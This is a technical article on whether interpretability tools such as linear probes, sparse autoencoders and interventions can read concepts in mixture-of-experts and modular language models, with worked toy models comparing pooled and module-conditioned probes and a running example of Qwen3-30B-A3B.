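# Whether interpretability methods that assume a shared basis can read modular and mixture-of-experts networks

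## Mixture-of-experts layers and the methods used to read them

Interpretability research studies how a trained neural network produces its outputs, and in particular what its internal numbers represent. It examines activation vectors, the lists of numbers that one part of the network produces while processing a piece of text. The usual tools represent a concept as a direction in the space of these vectors. If a text's vector extends far along the "French" direction, the text is probably French. Researchers developed these tools on dense networks, where every input passes through the same weights, and the tools mostly rely on the French direction being the same for every input.

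Modular networks give less reason to assume a shared basis. A modular network consists of subnetworks, called modules, and different inputs can pass through different ones. Suppose the activations of modules A and B both encode that a text is French, but A does so along a direction u_A and B along a different direction u_B. A single probe, which is a simple classifier, is then trained on activations from both modules without a record of which module was active. The probe would sometimes find the French texts, depending on how u_A and u_B lie relative to each other, what else the two modules encode along those directions, and where in the network the activations come from.

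The usual modular design for language models is the mixture of experts (MoE). An MoE layer holds many small subnetworks, called experts, and only a few of them process each token (a word or a piece of one). *The Expert Strikes Back* (Herbst, Wermter and Lee, 2026) calls MoE the dominant choice for scaling large language models, and *Multilingual Routing in Mixture-of-Experts* (Bandarkar, Yang and colleagues, 2025) calls it the new dominant paradigm. Four of the five large base models in the main comparison of the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) are MoE models. But the same release contained six dense models and only two MoE models, and all six dense models have 32 billion parameters or fewer, so dense designs were still normal at small sizes. All of this evidence concerns models with published weights.

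Other modular networks consist of separate subnetworks joined by narrow connections that carry only a few numbers. Others use adapters, which are small sets of extra weights trained on top of an existing model. *Routing in Gradient Space* (2026) adds eight low-rank adapters to the dense model Qwen3-8B and uses a router to select four at a time. *An Empirical Study of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (2026) adds adapters to the attention, experts and router of an existing mixture-of-experts model. A low-rank adapter of rank r can change the output of the weight matrix it modifies along at most r directions, and two adapters need not use the same directions.

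### One layer, step by step

Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open-weight model, is a useful running example because several research groups have studied its internals. Qwen's model card lists 48 layers and 30.5 billion parameters, of which 3.3 billion are active for any one token. Each layer has 128 experts and uses 8 of them per token, so the whole model has 6,144 experts. According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report*, it has no shared experts, which process every token in some other models.

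Every token has a vector that runs through the model from the first layer to the last, the residual stream. Layers read it and add to it, and never overwrite it:

r_next = r + Δr_attention + Δr_MoE

Attention brings in information from other tokens, and the MoE layer then processes each token separately. Hugging Face's *Qwen3MoE* documentation lists 2,048 as the default width of the residual stream, so r is a point in 2,048-dimensional space.

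The model normalises r before passing it to the MoE layer, dividing it by its root-mean-square size and multiplying each coordinate by a learned factor. The result is x. Doubling the length of r barely changes x, so the layer's output depends almost entirely on the direction of the residual stream.

The router then scores the experts with one matrix multiplication:

z = W_r x

W_r has 128 rows, one for each expert, and the score z_i is the dot product of row i with x. The router selects the set S of k experts with the highest scores (here k = 8). There are about 1.4 trillion ways to choose 8 experts from 128, and the *Qwen2 Technical Report* (2024) gives this variety of combinations as a reason for having many small experts instead of a few large ones.

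Each selected expert gets a gate weight, the number that multiplies its output:

g_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_{j in S} exp(z_j) for i in S, and g_i = 0 otherwise

The eight weights sum to 1 and are fairly even. Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SAE Interprets MoE*, averaged them over a large body of text at layer 30 and found that the averages fell gradually from 0.231 for the highest-ranked expert to 0.074 for the eighth. Because even the eighth expert's weight is well above zero, the layer's output can jump when the eighth and ninth scores are nearly tied and a tiny change in x swaps one expert for the other.

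Inside an expert the computation is a small feed-forward network of the SwiGLU type:

h = Swish(W_gate x) ⊙ (W_up x)

E(x) = W_down h

Here ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry, and Swish(t) = t·σ(t), where σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to between 0 and 1. The entries of h are the expert's neurons. Each neuron computes two dot products with x, applies Swish to one and multiplies the results. Each expert has its own W_gate, W_up and W_down. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, each expert has 768 neurons.

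The layer's output is the weighted sum

y = Σ_i g_i E_i(x)

and the model adds y to the residual stream. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, write the same sum one level further down, over single neurons:

y = Σ_i g_i Σ_j h_ij d_ij

where h_ij is the activation of neuron j in expert i and d_ij is the matching column of that expert's W_down. Each neuron therefore contributes along one fixed output direction, scaled by its activation and by its expert's gate weight. A layer of Qwen3-30B-A3B has 98,304 such directions in a space of 2,048 dimensions. The eight active experts alone bring 6,144 of them to a single token.

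In these terms, u_A is whatever combination of output columns expert A uses for French, and u_B is expert B's. Routing evidence makes it plausible that a model like this has several experts that handle French. Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Multilingualism in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs*, measured how often Qwen3-30B-A3B selects each expert for each of ten languages, and counted an expert as exclusive to a language when that language dominated its use. High-resource languages, including French, have very few exclusive experts. When Chen and colleagues blocked the French-exclusive experts in the early layers, accuracy on mathematics problems in French barely changed, going from 86.4% to 87.2%. The same operation on Swahili cut accuracy from 54.8% to 6.8%. French text evidently passes through experts that also serve other languages, and each of these could mark French in its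 own way, though selection counts cannot show whether they do.

How much experts specialise by language seems to depend on load balancing, the training pressure that spreads tokens evenly over the experts. *ST-MoE* (2022) found no language specialisation in an earlier multilingual model, whose routers sent English, Japanese, French and Chinese tokens to the same experts. It attributed this to balancing load within small groups of text. Each group contained only one or a few languages, so balancing within it pushed every expert to take every language. *Demons in the Detail* (2025) balanced load over the whole training batch and found that experts then specialised more by subject. Qwen3 also balances load over the whole batch, so older findings about routing may not carry over to it.

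### Four places to read

The equations leave four places where an interpretability method can take its measurements.

| Place | What a method reads | Size in Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|
| Layer input | x | 2,048 numbers |
| Routing decision | scores z, selected set S, gate weights g | 128 scores, 8 non-zero gate weights |
| Neurons inside an expert | h_i | 768 numbers for each active expert |
| Expert outputs | each E_i(x) before the sum, or y after it | 8 vectors of 2,048 numbers, or one |

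All 128 experts in the layer receive the same input vector, x. They have not yet processed it, so they cannot have encoded French in different ways. But experts in earlier layers have already run, and their outputs are part of the residual stream from which x comes.

The routing decision is the easiest thing to record. Bandarkar and colleagues and Chen and colleagues both use it to compare how a model distributes tokens over its experts in different languages. A count of selections doesn't show what each expert computes, and a selected expert may still contribute a vector close to zero.

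Herbst and colleagues train a separate probe on each expert's neurons, using only the tokens the router sent to that expert. A probe can therefore miss information that is in the routing decision. If the router sent expert A only French tokens, for example, a probe on A would have no other language to compare them with. Zhou and colleagues also start from the neurons, but they rank the neurons from all of a layer's experts together, by the size of each neuron's contribution to y.

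Experts' outputs look different before and after the sum. Before it, a researcher has eight labelled vectors and knows which expert produced which. After it there is only y, and y alone does not reveal who contributed what. Zhuo and colleagues read y but keep the separate outputs as well, which lets them use a convenient fact: a linear measurement of a sum is the sum of the measurements. For any direction w,

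w·y = Σ_i g_i (w·E_i(x))

so a score read from the total divides exactly into one share for each active expert.

### Probes, superposition and sparse autoencoders

A linear probe is the simplest reading instrument. Given an activation vector a from any of the four places, it estimates the probability that the input has some property:

p = σ(w·a + b)

Training on labelled examples, such as French and non-French texts, sets the probe's direction w and offset b. High accuracy on new examples shows that a linear readout can recover the information, but not that the network uses it. The probe in the opening example is a pooled probe, which has one w for all modules. A module-conditioned probe instead has a separate direction w_m and offset b_m for each module m.

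If u_A and u_B are perpendicular and neither expert writes anything else along the other's direction, a pooled probe can use w = u_A + u_B to detect both. If expert B also uses u_A for something unrelated, such as legal language, any single w is a compromise between the two experts, and the probe is somewhat less accurate.

Herbst and colleagues use a stricter variant, the k-sparse probe, which may look at only k neurons. (This k has nothing to do with the number of selected experts.) For each neuron they compute the difference between its average activation on positive and on negative examples,

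|E[h_j | French] − E[h_j | not French]|

where E stands for the average, and they keep the k neurons with the largest differences. If a probe with k = 1 already does well, the expert has a neuron that comes close to being a detector for the concept.

Often no such neuron exists, and the standard explanation is superposition: a network can store more features than it has dimensions if it gives them overlapping, nearly perpendicular directions. As a formula, with unit-length directions v_j and feature strengths f_j,

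a = Σ_j f_j v_j, with j running from 1 to m and m larger than the dimension of a

This works only if most of the f_j are zero on any given input. Reading out feature k by a dot product gives

v_k·a = f_k + Σ_{j≠k} f_j (v_j·v_k)

The second term is interference from the other active features. It is small as long as few features are active and their directions are nearly perpendicular. As a side effect, single neurons become polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated concepts, whereas a monosemantic neuron responds to just one.

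A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to recover the directions v_j without labels. It turns an activation vector into a long list of mostly zero numbers and then rebuilds the vector from that list. In the version that Zhuo and colleagues train on the summed output y,

f = TopK(ReLU(W_enc y + b_enc))

ŷ = W_dec f + b_dec

ReLU sets negative entries to zero, and TopK keeps only a fixed number of the largest. Training minimizes the difference between ŷ and y. The columns of W_dec form the dictionary, a learned set of directions, and each entry of f is the activation of one latent. Zhuo and colleagues use dictionaries of 2^20 (about a million) directions for a 2,048-dimensional space. The usual measure of fit is explained variance, the fraction of the variation in the activations that the reconstruction captures.

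Which latents are active changes from token to token, but the dictionary does not. It contains the same directions whichever eight experts produced y.

### What "shared basis" can mean

A basis is, loosely, the set of directions used to describe a vector. People who say that a layer's experts share a basis may mean any of three things.

The weakest form of the assumption is that the modules use the same vector space. This is true by construction at the experts' outputs, because the model can add the vectors E_i(x) only if they all have 2,048 coordinates in the same order. Inside the experts it is effectively false. Each expert has 768 neurons, but neuron 5 of one does not correspond to neuron 5 of another. Shuffling the neurons of a single expert (the rows of W_gate and W_up, and the columns of W_down to match) leaves the expert's function unchanged. A pooled probe on raw neuron activations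 would therefore compare positions whose order is arbitrary.

A much stronger claim is that a concept has the same direction in every module, so that u_A = u_B. This is the shared-basis assumption, and a pooled probe relies on it. The equations of the MoE layer don't imply it. Training might produce it, since later layers take the sum as input and it could be useful for French to be represented the same way whichever expert wrote it, but training might equally leave each expert with its own code that later layers have learned to handle.

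Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* that a claim about such directions is well defined only for a given model, place in the model, definition of the feature and dataset. One of their examples is a dense network trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes reached only 62–75% accuracy at telling black stones from white ones, but 99% at telling "my" stones from "your" stones. A black stone belongs to the player whose turn it is on one move and usually to the opponent on the next, so a network that encodes ownership has no fixed direction for "black". A feature's direction can therefore depend on context even in a network without modules, and in an MoE layer it could also depend on which experts are active.

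The remaining claim is that one dictionary is large enough for all modules. This can be true even when u_A and u_B differ, because a large dictionary has room for both. But if the 128 experts together handle more concepts than the dictionary has entries, the dictionary is too small even when every concept has one common direction. In the worst case, each expert writes a concept differently, and the dictionary needs 128 entries for that concept instead of one. An SAE that uses two latents for French, one for expert A's version and one for expert B's, may still reconstruct both outputs almost perfectly. Its explained variance would be very high, but would not show that the two latents represent the same concept.

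## When one linear readout fails on module-specific codes

A small model with exact answers shows how much a pooled probe loses when modules encode the same concept differently. Let c be +1 if a text is French and −1 if it isn't, each half the time. One of M modules is active on each input. All modules are equally likely, and which one is active has nothing to do with c. The activation is

a = c e_m + n

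where e_m is the direction that module m uses for French and n is Gaussian noise with standard deviation s in every coordinate. The directions e_1, ..., e_M have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another. The noise stands for everything else in the activation, such as other concepts. An MoE layer is messier than this, because several experts are active at once and the router often does send French texts to particular experts.

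### Perpendicular codes

A module-conditioned probe has a record of which module was active, so it can read along that module's direction alone:

e_m·a = c + noise of standard deviation s

It predicts c from the sign and is right with probability Φ(1/s), where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below t.

A pooled probe needs one direction for all modules. The symmetric choice is w = e_1 + ... + e_M, which gives

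w·a = c + noise of standard deviation s√M

The signal is as large as before, but the probe now picks up noise from all M directions, and M − 1 of them contain no information about c on that input. The probe is right with probability Φ(1/(s√M)). No other pooled linear probe does better in this model. Tilting w towards one module raises accuracy there by less than it lowers accuracy elsewhere, because Φ flattens as its argument grows.

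For s = 0.5, the module-conditioned probe has 97.7% accuracy for any number of modules M. The pooled probe's accuracy falls from 92.1% with 2 modules to 69.1% with 16 and 57.0% with 128, the number of experts in a layer of Qwen3-30B-A3B.

The noise causes this loss. If s were close to zero, the pooled probe would be nearly perfect with any number of modules. But a real layer is unlikely to have so little noise, because perpendicular codes use many dimensions. If each concept used 128 perpendicular directions, a 2,048-dimensional space would hold only 16 concepts. A layer that stores more has to let their codes overlap, and every readout then picks up interference from other concepts.

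In *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) distinguish concepts that are linearly encoded, meaning that the activation is a weighted sum of concept directions, from concepts that a linear map can recover. For a million concepts with 100 active at once, they estimate that recovery takes about 920 dimensions with a nonlinear method and about 20,000 with a linear one. These are rough figures from scaling formulas with the unknown constants set to 1. If each concept had a separate code in each of 128 experts, still with 100 codes active at once, the same formulas would give about 1,400 and 30,500 dimensions. The increase is modest because the required dimensions grow with the logarithm of the number of codes. On these estimates, a nonlinear method could recover all the module-specific codes from a 2,048-dimensional activation, but a linear probe could not read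 them reliably.

### Opposite codes

Now suppose two modules use the same direction v with opposite signs, so that a = c v + n in module A and a = −c v + n in module B. Every pooled linear probe is then right exactly half the time, because any accuracy above chance in A is offset by an equal shortfall in B. A nonlinear probe on a does no better, because an activation near +v is equally likely to come from a French text in A or a non-French text in B, and nothing else in a distinguishes the two.

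Uneven routing can hide the problem. If 80% of inputs go through A and s = 0.5, a probe that reads along v is 78.6% accurate overall but only 2.3% accurate on the inputs that go through B. The overall accuracy alone would make the probe look like a mediocre but working French detector.

The Othello network described earlier is a real example of opposite codes, though the codes differ between odd and even moves rather than between modules. *Emergent World Representations* (2022), which introduced the network, recovered the board with a small nonlinear probe but got poor results from linear ones. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) reported that in the later layers the nonlinear probe reached about 98% accuracy, while a linear probe that classified squares as black, white or empty stayed at about 75%. *Linear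 Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) also found that linear probes do far better when squares are labelled "mine" and "yours" instead of black and white.

The 75% is higher than the two-module model's 50%, probably because empty squares are empty for both players. Roughly half the squares are empty when averaged over a game, so a probe that finds all of them and guesses the colour of every disc would score close to 75%.

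In *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, Nanda also trained a linear black/white probe on only the odd moves or only the even moves, which amounts to conditioning on the module. The probe was nearly perfect on those moves. With its output flipped, it also worked reasonably well on the other half, as one would expect if the two codes are close to exact opposites.

### When pooling works anyway

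Perpendicular and opposite codes are two points on a scale. Let the modules' directions u_1, ..., u_M have length 1, and let every pair have the same cosine ρ, which is 1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. The best pooled probe that treats all modules alike uses their sum, and it is right with probability

Φ( √((1 + (M − 1)ρ) / M) / s )

With ρ = 0 this reduces to the earlier formula, and with M = 2 and ρ = −1 it gives 50%. A moderate positive cosine recovers most of the lost accuracy. With 16 modules and s = 0.5, raising ρ from 0 to 0.5 lifts the pooled probe from 69.1% to 92.8%. Adding more modules then barely lowers accuracy, which never falls below Φ(√ρ/s), or 92.1%, because the pooled probe can rely on a component that all modules share.

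Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, found such a component in dense language models. Earlier truth probes, trained on statements like "The city of Bhopal is in India", had failed on statements containing "not". Bürger and colleagues modelled the activation of a statement on topic i as

a = μ_i + τ t_G + τ p t_P

where μ_i is the topic's average activation, τ is +1 for true and −1 for false statements, and p is +1 for affirmative and −1 for negated ones. The truth direction is therefore t_G + t_P for affirmative statements and t_G − t_P for negated ones. A probe trained only on affirmative statements mixes the two vectors, and the t_P part misleads it on negated statements. Along t_G alone, true and false statements of both kinds separated with an AUROC of 0.98 in LLaMA3-8B. (AUROC is the chance that a random true statement scores higher than a random false one, so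 0.5 is guessing.)

Any two module codes of equal length can be split into half their sum and half their difference. A pooled probe can use only the half-sum, which is nonzero unless the codes are exact opposites. Its size may vary between networks. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) proposes that transfer from affirmative to negated statements depends more on the language model than on the type of probe.

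But a component shared by the conditions in the training data may not extend to other conditions. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) fitted a "factuality" direction in the dense model Gemma 3 to correct and incorrect answers to yes/no questions. When the user declared an "opposite day" and the conversation included some reversed answers, the incorrect answers scored as more factual than the correct ones. The researchers then added opposite-day examples to the training data to find a steadier direction. In a replayed conversation about the model's consciousness, that direction still worked for general questions, but the scores for questions about consciousness reversed. A pooled probe trained on the experts that are common in one body of text could fail in the same way on text that the router sends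 to other experts.

Where a probe reads can also make codes more alike. *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats* (Ichmoukhamedov and Martens, 2025) found that lie detection transferred poorly from short conversations ending in a lie to longer ones where the lie came earlier. Ending every conversation with the same key phrase made it transfer much better.

A pooled probe can also succeed without any agreement between the modules, if the activation contains a spare copy of the concept in a common direction g:

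a = c e_m + c g + n

With 16 modules, s = 0.5, and a unit vector g perpendicular to every e_m, the pooled probe's accuracy rises from 69.1% to 98.0%. An earlier layer could have written the copy into the residual stream, and a probe on the stream after the MoE layer would still detect it. Good pooled accuracy there is therefore weak evidence that the experts share a code. Probing the experts' outputs before the model adds them to the stream excludes the copy already in the stream, but the experts could still pass on a copy from their input.

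### What a nonlinear probe recovers, and what it may compute for itself

If module A encodes c along v and module B encodes it along −v, a nonlinear probe can still recover c, provided the activation a also reveals which module was active. Suppose a has a positive component along some direction h in module A and a negative one in module B. The product (h·a)(v·a) then has the sign of c in both modules, although neither factor alone gives any information about c. Nanda suspects that the nonlinear Othello probe computed something like this from "I am playing white" and "this square has my colour".

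When the modules' codes are perpendicular, a nonlinear probe can gain much less over a linear one. One simple nonlinear rule picks the direction e_m along which the activation is largest in absolute value and reads its sign. With 16 modules and s = 0.5, this rule is right about 74% of the time, compared with 69.1% for the pooled linear probe and 97.7% for the probe that has the module label. The rule often picks the wrong direction because noise along one of the 15 inactive directions exceeds the signal along the active one. In an MoE layer, the module label is already available from the router's recorded decision.

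A more powerful probe can compute the answer itself instead of reading it from the network's activations. For example, a big enough probe could take the moves from an Othello network's activations and work out the board by playing through the game. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposed a way to measure this risk. For part-of-speech tagging, its control task gives each word a random but fixed tag, so a probe can succeed only by memorising words. On the language model ELMo, a linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, so the extra capacity mostly helped it memorise words. Cutting the hidden layer to 10 units lowered the control score to 80.6% and barely affected the real-task score, whereas dropout, then the most popular way to restrain probes, helped little.

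Researchers disagree about what the gap between the two scores means. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that memorising words is part of knowing a language, so there is no reason to prefer probes that are bad at it. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that control accuracy dropped substantially on a randomly initialised model, so control accuracy depends on the representation as well as the probe.

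In *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, Davies and Khakzar (2024) review arguments for linear probes, including that they are simple and that a classifier has to make its classes linearly separable in its last layer. They point out that the argument about separability doesn't carry over to earlier layers, where a network may well store information nonlinearly.

A linear probe can succeed even on activations that reflect no learning. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, simulated an untrained network with random weights and found that a linear probe recovered the two variables behind its inputs almost perfectly once the network was about 100 units wide. With enough random features, some weighted sum of them will approximate almost any smooth quantity. They therefore suggest also predicting the activations from the variables.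 In their simulation, this explained about 20% of the variance in the activations of the untrained network and 99% for a network trained with a penalty on large readout weights.

The vision model DINOv3 fell in between. A linear probe explained 88% of the variance in the positions of objects in a picture, but the positions explained only 18% of the variance in the activations (2% for an untrained copy). High probe accuracy is therefore poor evidence that the probe has found one of the main directions the network uses. A code with a low reverse score can still be useful, because one concept among thousands will always account for little of the variance.

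### One concept split over many latents

An SAE handles perpendicular codes differently. For simplicity, let c be 1 for French texts and 0 for others, and ignore the noise, so that a French text gives the activation e_m. If the SAE has only one latent for French, the best single direction is the average of all the e_m, scaled to length 1. It captures 1/M of each activation's squared length, or about 6% for 16 modules. With 16 latents, one for each e_m, the reconstruction is perfect, and each French text still activates only one of them. Training rewards good reconstruction from few active latents, so a large enough dictionary should end up with 16 latents for French.

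The information survives, but a researcher who checks the latents one at a time would find 16 weak French detectors, each of which fires only on French texts and misses 15 out of 16 of them. Adding up the 16 activations solves this problem, but the researcher has to know which latents belong together. If there is noise, the sum also works better than the pooled probe, because the encoder sets small values to zero before they are added. Training a dictionary for each expert makes the split explicit, but the researcher still has to match the latents. A crosscoder, which is a sparse model with a separate output direction for each space it reconstructs, can use one latent for both versions of a concept.

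Opposite codes cause the reverse problem. The same vector v represents "French" in module A and "not French" in module B, so the SAE gives both the same latent. The SAE reconstructs every activation, but that latent responds to two contradictory conditions.

All of this assumes that training finds the right directions. In experiments on synthetic data with known concepts, Barin-Pacela and colleagues found that it often does not. SAEs did badly on combinations of concepts that had not occurred together in training, and the directions in their learned dictionaries were substantially wrong. Replacing the SAE's encoder with a slower algorithm that searches for the best sparse code for each input did not solve the problem, but the same algorithm recovered the concepts almost perfectly when given the true dictionary. In a modular network, a familiar concept in an unfamiliar module could be such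 a new combination.

### What changes when the coordinates change

Activations have no single correct coordinate system. Multiplying every activation by an invertible matrix T (a′ = T a) may rotate, stretch or shear the space, but it loses no information. If the weights that take these activations as input change to compensate, the network computes the same function. Interpretability methods differ in whether their results also stay the same under this change of coordinates.

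An ordinary linear probe without regularisation is unaffected by any such change. Setting w′ = (T⁻¹)ᵀ w gives

w′·a′ = w·a

so every readout that was possible before is still possible, with the same accuracy. A penalty on the length of w breaks this, because a readout with short weights in one coordinate system may need long ones in another. Rotations preserve lengths, so they remain harmless. The effect can be large in practice. In the DINOv3 experiments, a fixed penalty held the untrained network's score down to 33% of the variance explained, and choosing the penalty by cross-validation doubled it to 66%. The untrained features varied less, so reading them took larger weights.

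For sparse dictionaries, Barin-Pacela and colleagues give the standard objective, here for activations y_i, codes f_i and a dictionary W:

minimise Σ_i ( ½‖y_i − W f_i‖² + λ‖f_i‖₁ ), with every column of W at most length 1

‖f‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values in f, and λ sets how strongly training favours sparse codes. Without the limit on column length, training could reduce the penalty by shrinking f and enlarging W. A rotation Q turns the dictionary into QW without changing the errors, column lengths or codes. Stretching one direction makes errors there count more in the loss and changes the column lengths, so the best dictionary may contain different latents.

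MoE layers scale each expert's output by its gate weight. In the Qwen3 layer described earlier, the top-ranked expert's average weight was about three times the eighth-ranked expert's. If their outputs are the same size before weighting, the same relative error in the eighth expert's contribution adds only about a tenth as much to the reconstruction loss of an SAE trained on the sum. Training therefore puts less pressure on the SAE to learn separate latents for that expert's concepts.

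Reading neurons one by one fails after a rotation, because each new coordinate is a mixture of old ones. Only reordering the neurons or rescaling each one separately preserves the results. Davies and Khakzar also warn that neurons are not guaranteed to match concepts one-to-one. There is still a reason to examine individual neurons inside an expert, because the Swish function acts on each neuron separately and a rotation would change what the expert computes. There is no comparable reason to examine single coordinates of the residual stream.

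Cosines between directions from two independently trained networks are meaningless on their own, because rotating one network's activations, and its weights to match, changes the cosines without changing either network's behaviour. Cosines computed across two experts' neurons have the same problem, because the neurons are in arbitrary order. The experts' output directions do lie in one space, so cosines between them are meaningful, but a low value is hard to interpret because two random directions in 2,048 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02 in magnitude. Lee and colleagues note that this weakened a well-known finding that unrelated concepts have perpendicular directions, since random vectors do too.

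### Pooled, module-conditioned and shuffled-module probes

The obvious test for module-specific codes is to compare a pooled probe with a module-conditioned one, but the conditioned probe could do better for other reasons. In a 2,048-dimensional space, a pooled probe has 2,049 parameters, while a probe conditioned on 128 modules has 262,272. The conditioned probe also receives the module label, which may predict the concept. If expert A gets mostly French tokens, knowing that expert A was active is already good evidence that the token is French.

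A shuffled-module probe controls for both. It has the same structure as the conditioned probe, but before training and testing, the researcher randomly swaps module labels among tokens with the same value of c. This breaks the link between label and activation, whereas renaming the modules would only make the probe learn the same weights under new names. Each module label keeps the same number of tokens, and the labels still reveal as much about c as before, because they are swapped only within French and within non-French tokens.

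Any remaining advantage of the true labels comes from differences between the modules' activations, which may be in the average activation as well as in the code for the concept. Subtracting each module's average first removes most of that ambiguity, provided the proportion of French tokens is similar in all modules. The shuffled probe also avoids most of the dispute about control tasks, because it performs the real task on the real activations.

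With s = 0.5 and unlimited training data, the probes would score as follows.

| Code for the concept | Pooled | Module-conditioned | Shuffled-module |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same direction in all modules | 97.7% | 97.7% | 97.7% |
| Perpendicular, 2 modules | 92.1% | 97.7% | 92.1% |
| Perpendicular, 16 modules | 69.1% | 97.7% | 69.1% |
| Cosine 0.5, 16 modules | 92.8% | 97.7% | 92.8% |
| Opposite, 2 modules | 50.0% | 97.7% | 50.0% |
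| Perpendicular, 16 modules, with a spare copy | 98.0% | 99.8% | 98.0% |

With limited data, the conditioned and shuffled probes both lose accuracy because they fit each set of weights on only a fraction of the tokens. The pooled probe may then score higher even if the codes differ, so the test should compare true labels with shuffled ones. The last row is a hard case for this test because the codes are perpendicular, but the spare copy leaves the true labels an advantage of under two points.

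Training a probe on one module and testing it on another compares their codes more directly. In the model above, a probe trained on A and tested on B is right with probability Φ(ρ/s), so its accuracy is at chance when the codes are perpendicular and far below chance, at 2.3%, when they are opposite. Kutluozen and colleagues ran a similar test on DINOv3, using two drawing styles in place of modules and centring the activations within each style. The correlation between predicted and true positions fell from 0.91 within a style to 0.65 across styles, so the directions evidently overlapped but were not the same.

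MoE layers with eight active experts have far too many combinations of experts to train a probe for each. A researcher can instead give every expert its own direction w_i and add up the readings from the separate outputs, Σ_i g_i (w_i·E_i(x)).

Experts that rarely process inputs containing a concept are harder to compare because they offer few examples. *Beyond Routing* (2026) addressed this shortage in vision models with 4, 8 and 16 experts by forcing every image through every expert. How strongly the router favoured an expert for an image had no linear relation to how strongly that expert responded to it. However, some of the forced inputs are ones the expert would never process in normal use.

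### From readable to used

Information about a concept can be present in an activation without being linearly readable, as when two modules encode the concept in opposite directions and the activation also indicates which module was active. Information can also be linearly readable without the network using it. Lee and colleagues' definition of a linear representation therefore has separate conditions for forming one and for using it. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) gives an example from a speech model tuned to identify speakers. Phonetic information was still decodable from the model's top layers, although it accounted for a negligible share of the variation there.

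Showing that a model uses a direction requires an intervention. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes the approach of Elazar and colleagues, who find a concept's direction with a probe, remove it from the activations and measure how much the model's performance changes. *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?* (2026) likewise identifies a direction for the sound of the next word, then tests whether the model uses it to choose between "a" and "an". In the Othello network, Nanda and colleagues added the "mine" or "yours" direction to the residual stream to flip a disc's colour. After the edit, the network's predicted moves contained an average of 0.10 errors for the altered board, compared with 2.72 if it had ignored the edit.

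Module-specific codes can make this kind of test misleading. If 16 modules use perpendicular codes for a concept, removing the pooled probe's direction from every activation takes out only a sixteenth of each code's squared length. The network's behaviour would probably change little, and a researcher could wrongly conclude that it doesn't use the concept. If two modules use opposite codes, adding v pushes the activation towards "French" in one and away from it in the other, so the average effect may be close to zero. Lampinen and colleagues saw something similar in Gemma 3, where steering along one direction had very different effects at different points in a conversation.

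The intervention should therefore use each module's own direction, with a random direction of the same length as a control. A researcher can also add expert B's direction for French while only expert A is active. If that changes the model's output as much as adding A's own direction does, the two codes are interchangeable for later layers, even though a probe needs separate weights to read them.

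## Small networks in which the features and modules are known

The calculations above assumed particular codes. The easiest way to check which codes training produces is to use a small network and artificial data, because the researcher chooses the features and knows which module processed each input.

### A toy mixture of experts

In *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*, Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025) trained small MoE networks to compress a list of numbers and then recover it. Their design extends a dense toy model of superposition from Elhage et al. (2022, Transformer Circuits Thread).

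Each input x is a list of n numbers, one for each feature. A feature is zero with probability S and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1, independently of the other features. Expert e has a matrix W_e that maps the n features to m hidden numbers, with m smaller than n, and it uses the same matrix to map them back:

h_e = W_e x

x̂_e = ReLU(W_eᵀ h_e + b_e)

The router selects and weights k experts in the same way as in Qwen3-30B-A3B, and the network's output x′ is the weighted sum of their reconstructions. Training minimises

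Σ_i I_i (x_i − x′_i)²

where I_i is the importance of feature i.

Column i of W_e, written w_i below, is the direction that expert e uses for feature i in its hidden space. Nobody needs a probe to find the code, because it is written in the weights. The length of w_i shows how fully the expert represents the feature, from 0 (not at all) to about 1. The dot products between columns show how much the features interfere with one another. Chaudhari and colleagues combine the two into a feature's dimensionality, the share of a hidden dimension that it has to itself:

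D_i = ‖w_i‖² / Σ_j (ŵ_i·w_j)²

Here ŵ_i is w_i scaled to length 1, and the sum includes j = i. A feature perpendicular to all others has D_i = 1. Two features that point in opposite directions along a single dimension each have D_i = 1/2. This arrangement works as long as the two are rarely active together, because ReLU sets the negative reconstruction of the inactive one to zero.

The main comparison uses 20 features, each active on a tenth of inputs, with importance falling by 30% from one feature to the next. The dense model has 6 hidden dimensions. The MoE has three experts with 2 dimensions each, and the router selects one expert per input. The dense model represented 10 features and the MoE 8. Any feature in the dense model could interfere with any other, but in the MoE only features in the same expert interfered, so its table of dot products between features has three separate blocks.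 The design guarantees the zeros between the blocks, whatever the experts learn, because two experts that never process the same input can't interfere.

### Less superposition, but a higher loss

For a second comparison, Chaudhari and colleagues used 100 equally important features and divided 20 hidden dimensions among more and more experts.

| Model | Hidden dimensions in total | Hidden dimensions active per input |
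|---|---|---|
| Dense | 20 | 20 |
| 4 experts of 5 dimensions, 1 active | 20 | 5 |
| 10 experts of 2 dimensions, 2 active | 20 | 4 |
| 20 experts of 1 dimension, 5 active | 20 | 5 |

They measured superposition as the number of features per dimension:

(1/k) Σ_e p_e ‖W_e‖² / m

The term ‖W_e‖² is the sum of the squared entries of W_e, which is roughly the number of features that expert e represents, and p_e is how much the network uses that expert. The dense model had the most features per dimension. This ratio fell as the number of experts grew, towards 1, at which every feature could have its own dimension.

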